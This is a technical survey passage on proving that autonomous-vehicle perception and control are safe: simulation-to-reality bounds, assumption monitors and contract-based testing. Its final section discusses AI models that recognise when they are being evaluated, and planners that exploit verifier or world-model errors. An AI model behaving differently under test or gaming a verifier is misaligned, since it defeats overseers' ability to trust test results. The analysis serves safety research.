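Simulators can make perception look either worse or better than it is, and when they make it look better, a bound from simulation may not hold on the road. *S2R-Bench* (2025) shows both errors. It compares detection results on real recordings of conditions such as snow and fog with results on data to which software added similar effects. For one combination of radar and camera, one program's light snow gave results 12% lower than real snow, while another program's medium snow gave results 10% to 11% higher. The software simulated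 fog most accurately and unusual brightness poorly.

*DriveE2E* (2025) compares the detector BEVFormer on simulated drives and on nuScenes, a dataset of real drives, with the simulated sensors set up to match. Performance dropped from one to the other, mainly because of differences in the sensor data and less because of differences in the surroundings. Similar drops occur between real datasets recorded by different vehicles, so even real images from one car may not support a claim about another. When training and test data came from the same kind of sensor, stronger models still scored higher. That is enough to choose between two detectors, but a proof about the whole system requires the detector's actual miss rate.

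### What paired data can establish

Testers can measure the gap between simulation and reality directly by comparing a real image with a simulated image of the same scene. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) does this with KITTI, a set of real drives, and Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates KITTI's camera path in simulation frame by frame. It runs three fixed networks on the pairs, one to estimate the steering angle, one to find the drivable area and one to find lane lines.

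Such pairs can give a simple bound. Call a pair a surprise if the component misses on the real image but not on the simulated one. Then

real miss rate ≤ simulated miss rate + surprise rate.

Suppose a detector misses 5% of a million simulated images. Suppose also that we pair 300 real images with simulated versions, and the detector never misses a real image when it detects the simulated one. Then, with 95% confidence, such mismatches occur in less than 1% of pairs, so the real miss rate is below about 6%. The 300 real images alone, with 15 misses, would only give a bound of about 7.6%.

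The pairs help here because the simulator predicts the misses. If the detector never misses on real or simulated images, the pairs and the real images alone both give 1%, so simulated images don't reduce the number of real ones that testers need. The pairs also have to represent operating conditions, and somebody has to rebuild each real scene in the simulator.

For whole runs, testers can score each pair by the greatest distance between the real vehicle and the simulated one. As with DryVR's tubes, the next pair's score will be no larger than the largest among 99 pairs with a probability of at least 99%. If every simulated run is proven to stay at least 50 centimetres from a wall and the largest score is 30 centimetres, the real vehicle will stay at least 20 centimetres away with the same probability. This method needs 99 real runs with the final controller and a way to track the vehicle.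 The bound can also be too large to be useful, because a tiny difference may lead the real car to pass an obstacle on the left and the simulated car to pass it on the right, even if both runs are safe.

Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, bound the gap at every state, not just along sampled runs. They train a neural network to output a bound for each state and demonstrate the method on a wheeled robot and a pendulum. Such bounds need a limit on how quickly the gap can change between samples. If the largest sampled gap is 3 centimetres, every state is within 20 centimetres of a sample, and the gap grows by at most 1 centimetre per 10 centimetres, then the gap is at most 5 centimetres everywhere.

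The method measures the gap between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator. Real-world data is used only to tune the simulator. Applying the method to the real world would mean placing a real robot at every sampled state. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) extends the approach to random disturbances, but its bound covers the average next state, so a single gust can push the system beyond the bound.

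*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) relates the gap to the amount of real data. A controller learns in simulation to keep its expected cost, such as a penalty for getting too close to obstacles, below a limit d. In the real world, it estimates hidden properties of its surroundings from N real samples. Its real cost is then at most

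d + Lε(N),

where ε(N) is the average error of the estimate and L limits how strongly that error affects the cost. More real samples usually reduce the excess. But ε(N) measures the distance to the true properties, which nobody knows, so the formula doesn't give engineers a number unless they can bound that error in some other way.

### Does the old proof hold in a new environment?

A system that passed its tests in one place may later operate in another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, ask how likely it is that the old model, and therefore the old proof, still applies. Their method has three steps:

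1. In the old environment, build an interval model like the one in the braking study, with a range for the probability of each report in each state.
2. Compute the lowest probability of safety that the model allows, 1 − β.
3. Collect runs in the new environment and compute the probability, 1 − γ, that the new error rates lie inside the old ranges.

The last step uses Bayesian statistics. It starts from a belief that treats all error rates as equally plausible, then updates this belief with the new data. For a detector with only two possible reports, k detections in n new images make a detection rate p plausible in proportion to

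pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The answer is the share of the area under this curve that lies over the old range. When there are more possible reports, Peper and colleagues draw many random sets of rates from the updated belief and count how often every rate in a set falls inside its range.

Suppose the detector found an obstacle in 180 of 200 old images. The Clopper-Pearson interval for its detection rate runs from 85.0% to 93.8%. New images would give these results:

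| New images | Detections | Probability that the old range still applies |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 96% |
| 20 | 18 | 49% |
| 200 | 160 | 2% |
| 200 | 198 | Below 0.1% |

With only 20 images, the same detection rate doesn't settle whether the old range still applies. In the last row, the detector has improved, but the old range almost certainly no longer applies. The method measures whether the new environment resembles the old one, not whether it is safe. If extra detections can't cause a crash, testers can drop the upper limit, and the improved detector will pass.

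If the new environment fits the model with probability 1 − γ, and a run is then safe with a probability of at least 1 − β, the overall probability of safety is at least (1 − γ)(1 − β). For example, if 1 − γ is 96% and 1 − β is 99%, the overall probability is at least 95%.

This calculation requires the ranges in all states to fit at once. Peper and colleagues call the lowest probability for any one state a conservative summary, but the probability that all states fit can't be higher than that and may be far lower. If each of 576 states has separate data and a 99% probability of fitting, the probability that they all fit is 0.3%. To reach 95% overall, each state would need about 99.99%. In the experiments, Peper and colleagues report the median over states because some states had very little data. Only half the states are sure to have a probability at least as high as the median, so it can't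 replace 1 − γ in the guarantee.

The old ranges have a similar problem, because the published algorithm divides the permitted error among the reports possible in one state but not among the states. At 95% confidence, up to about 29 of the 576 states could therefore have a wrong range.

Peper and colleagues' first experiment uses a simulated agent in a square with sides of 12 units. The agent has to come within 2 units of a target in fewer than 100 steps without hitting a wall. It knows its own position, but its estimates of the target's position contain random errors. The researchers built the model from 200 estimates in each of the 576 states. The guaranteed chance of success was 69% from the far corner and 84% from the nearest of the ten starts they tried. In the unchanged environment, the agent succeeded in every run, so the guarantee was very conservative.

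The guarantee also depends heavily on the grid's cell size. In a separate comparison, it rose from 3.6% with cells 1 unit wide to 99.98% with cells 0.5 units wide. The 69% figure also comes from 0.5-unit cells, so the two calculations must differ in something else, perhaps the starting point.

To change the environment, Peper and colleagues added a constant offset to the agent's estimates:

| Offset | Actual success rate | Median probability that the model fits |
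|---|---|---|
| None (four datasets) | 100% | 65% to 78% |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0% |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0% |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0% |

A threshold of 50% separates the old environment from all ten changed ones, but these were easy cases because even the smallest offset made the agent fail half its runs. Peper and colleagues left out smaller offsets because they couldn't tell whether those environments were outside the model. An offset that lowers the success rate from 100% to 95% would matter a great deal for a vehicle, and the experiment doesn't show whether the method would detect it.

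The second experiment uses the Mountain Car with noisy images. From two states, the guaranteed chance of reaching the top was 99.91%. In both, the car is already moving fast and is about three or four steps from its goal, so this figure covers only the end of the climb. The new data for this car had the original noise level, so the experiment didn't test a changed environment.

Both experiments took place in simulation. With a real car, the method would need images from every state in the new place and the car's true position from a better sensor. The method also assumes that the car's motion stays the same. If the new place has icy roads, the images may still fit the old model even though the proof no longer applies.

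### Monitoring the assumptions during operation

Conditions can also change after the last test. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) run a separate monitor for each assumption of a proof and combine the results. One of their systems is an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. Its proof assumes that the vehicle's position and heading are in a region where verification succeeded, and that its motion and measurements match the model's predictions.

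The first monitor tracks many estimates of the vehicle's state, weights them by how well they fit the measurements, and outputs the share of the weight inside the verified region. The second checks whether the model is consistent with the last four observations. Ruchkin and colleagues calibrate each monitor on recorded runs, so that when a monitor outputs 80%, its assumption holds about 80% of the time. The combined confidence is the product of the two, so confidences of 90% and 80% give 72%.

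The assumptions together imply safety, so the system is at least as likely to be safe as the assumptions are to hold. A monitor that doesn't overestimate the probability that the assumptions hold therefore doesn't overestimate the probability of safety. Low confidence is a useful warning only if broken assumptions usually lead to failure. In the experiments, they usually did. When the assumptions were broken, the underwater vehicle stayed safe in 6% of cases and a version of the Mountain Car in 18%.

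Multiplication treats the assumptions as independent. Ruchkin and colleagues describe this as conservative unless violations share a cause. For assumptions that must both hold, the opposite is true. The table shows the probabilities when each assumption holds 90% of the time:

| | Independent | Always fail together | Never fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 81% | 90% | 80% |
| At least one holds | 99% | 90% | 100% |

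When a proof needs two assumptions to hold and a shared cause can break both, multiplying their probabilities underestimates the chance that both hold, so the error is on the cautious side. Multiplying is too optimistic for redundant sensors such as Mobileye's two channels, where the proof needs only one to work, because a shared cause makes both more likely to fail together than the product of their failure probabilities.

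Ruchkin and colleagues tested the underwater vehicle in 194 simulated runs, with a 33% chance that a fin would stick and limit its turns. Given a random safe moment and a random unsafe one, the combined monitor had more confidence in the safe one 82% of the time, compared with 80% and 66% for the separate monitors. For the Mountain Car, the combined figure was 78%, compared with 70% and 67%. In the worst confidence band, the combined monitor overestimated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points for both systems. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warnings, not for final decisions about safety.

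A monitor can also miss a broken assumption. If a lane detector follows an old painted line 1 metre to the left of the real one, its estimates still change smoothly and agree with the car's motion, so a consistency check finds nothing wrong. Only a map or another sensor would reveal the error. A monitor can't check some other assumptions until the system relies on them. For example, it has little evidence that a car can brake hard if the car has never done so.

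Even a correct alarm may come too late. Suppose a car travels at 16 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 16 metres to stop. If a monitor needs six images, taken at ten per second, to raise an alarm, the car covers another 8 metres between the first and the last, so the alarm can't prevent a collision if the fault begins less than 24 metres from an obstacle. The underwater vehicle's controller runs once every two seconds, so its four observations span six seconds.

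An alarm helps only while a fallback, such as stopping, is still safe. Engineers therefore have to prove that the fallback is safe from every state in which the alarm might sound, and that proof can't depend on the assumption that has just failed.

### Using an abstract model to choose simulator runs

Engineers can look for broken assumptions before deployment by steering the simulator towards unusual situations. The VIVAS framework, which the European Space Agency funded, uses an abstract model to do this:

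1. Engineers describe the system and its surroundings as a simplified model with states and transitions.
2. They choose what the tests should cover, such as every combination of lanes that two other cars can occupy.
3. A model checker searches the model for a sequence of events that produces each combination.
4. The framework fills in concrete values, such as speeds and distances, and runs each scenario in a detailed simulator with the real AI software.
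5. It checks the recorded runs against the required properties and reports how much of the abstract model they covered.

If a combination occurs in one random run in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. The model checker can construct that combination directly. But running each combination once doesn't measure the failure rate, and the method can't cover situations that the abstract model leaves out.

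Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, in *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, add contracts for the components. The perception contract requires the estimated position of another car to be within 2 metres of its true position and in the correct lane. The control contract requires the car to brake when the estimated gap is no more than its braking distance plus a margin. They prove that these contracts, together with those for the surroundings, rule out a crash, and then check every contract on the simulator runs.

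Checking both whether the car crashed and whether each component met its contract helps locate a problem. If the car crashes and perception violated its contract, perception is a likely cause. If perception violated its contract without a crash, either the component has a hidden fault or the contract is too strict. If the car crashes although every component met its contract, the proof's premises about the abstract model or its connection to the simulator must be wrong, because the proof rules this case out.

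Goyal and colleagues applied the method to InterFuser, an AI driving system, on a simulated motorway. They found component failures that could have led to a crash but didn't, and crashes that the car could have avoided by acting in time. They assume that the car can brake at 4.6 metres per second squared, which gives a braking distance of 43 metres from 20 metres per second. They describe this value in a footnote as "averaged (eyeballed) from literature", so it still needs to be checked with real braking tests. Engineers could also check the contracts for the surroundings against recorded traffic, to see how often real drivers do things that the proof excludes.

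### Components that recognise a test

Sampling assumes that a component behaves the same way in tests and in operation. A lane detector may do worse on real images because they look different, but a general-purpose AI model may also behave differently because it has worked out that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests such models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that one model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on the findings, identifies the model as Claude Mythos 5.2. This figure does not show how often the model acted on that possibility. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema notes that Anthropic connected this model's awareness of a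 test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, but offered little estimate of how its behaviour changed. If only the other 4% of tests represent normal behaviour, 1,000 tests without a failure count as only 40, and the 95% bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 7%. If the model can recognise every test, no finite factor k connects the tests to operation. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes more realistic test environments in which models consider this possibility much less often.

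Another option is to rely less on the AI's behaviour in tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a framework with three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The framework resembles Hsieh's proof tree on a much larger scale. If the verifier checks every plan before the AI can carry it out, it doesn't matter whether the AI behaved differently in a test.

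The main objection is that nobody can validate a world model that covers everything a general-purpose AI might affect, including people. One reply is that the model can allow a wide range of outcomes instead of predicting exactly what will happen, as the vehicle models in earlier sections do. Engineers can also restrict the AI to a narrow task and use monitors to switch to a simpler system when observations contradict the model. These replies are convincing for a drone beside a wall, where people can measure the wind and the clearance. They are much weaker for an AI that negotiates contracts or designs medicines, because a model that allows everything people or cells might do would rule out almost no harm. A capable planner also makes errors in the world model more dangerous. Random tests may rarely encounter a situation that the model describes wrongly, but an AI searching for plans that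 pass the verifier may choose one that passes only because of such an error.
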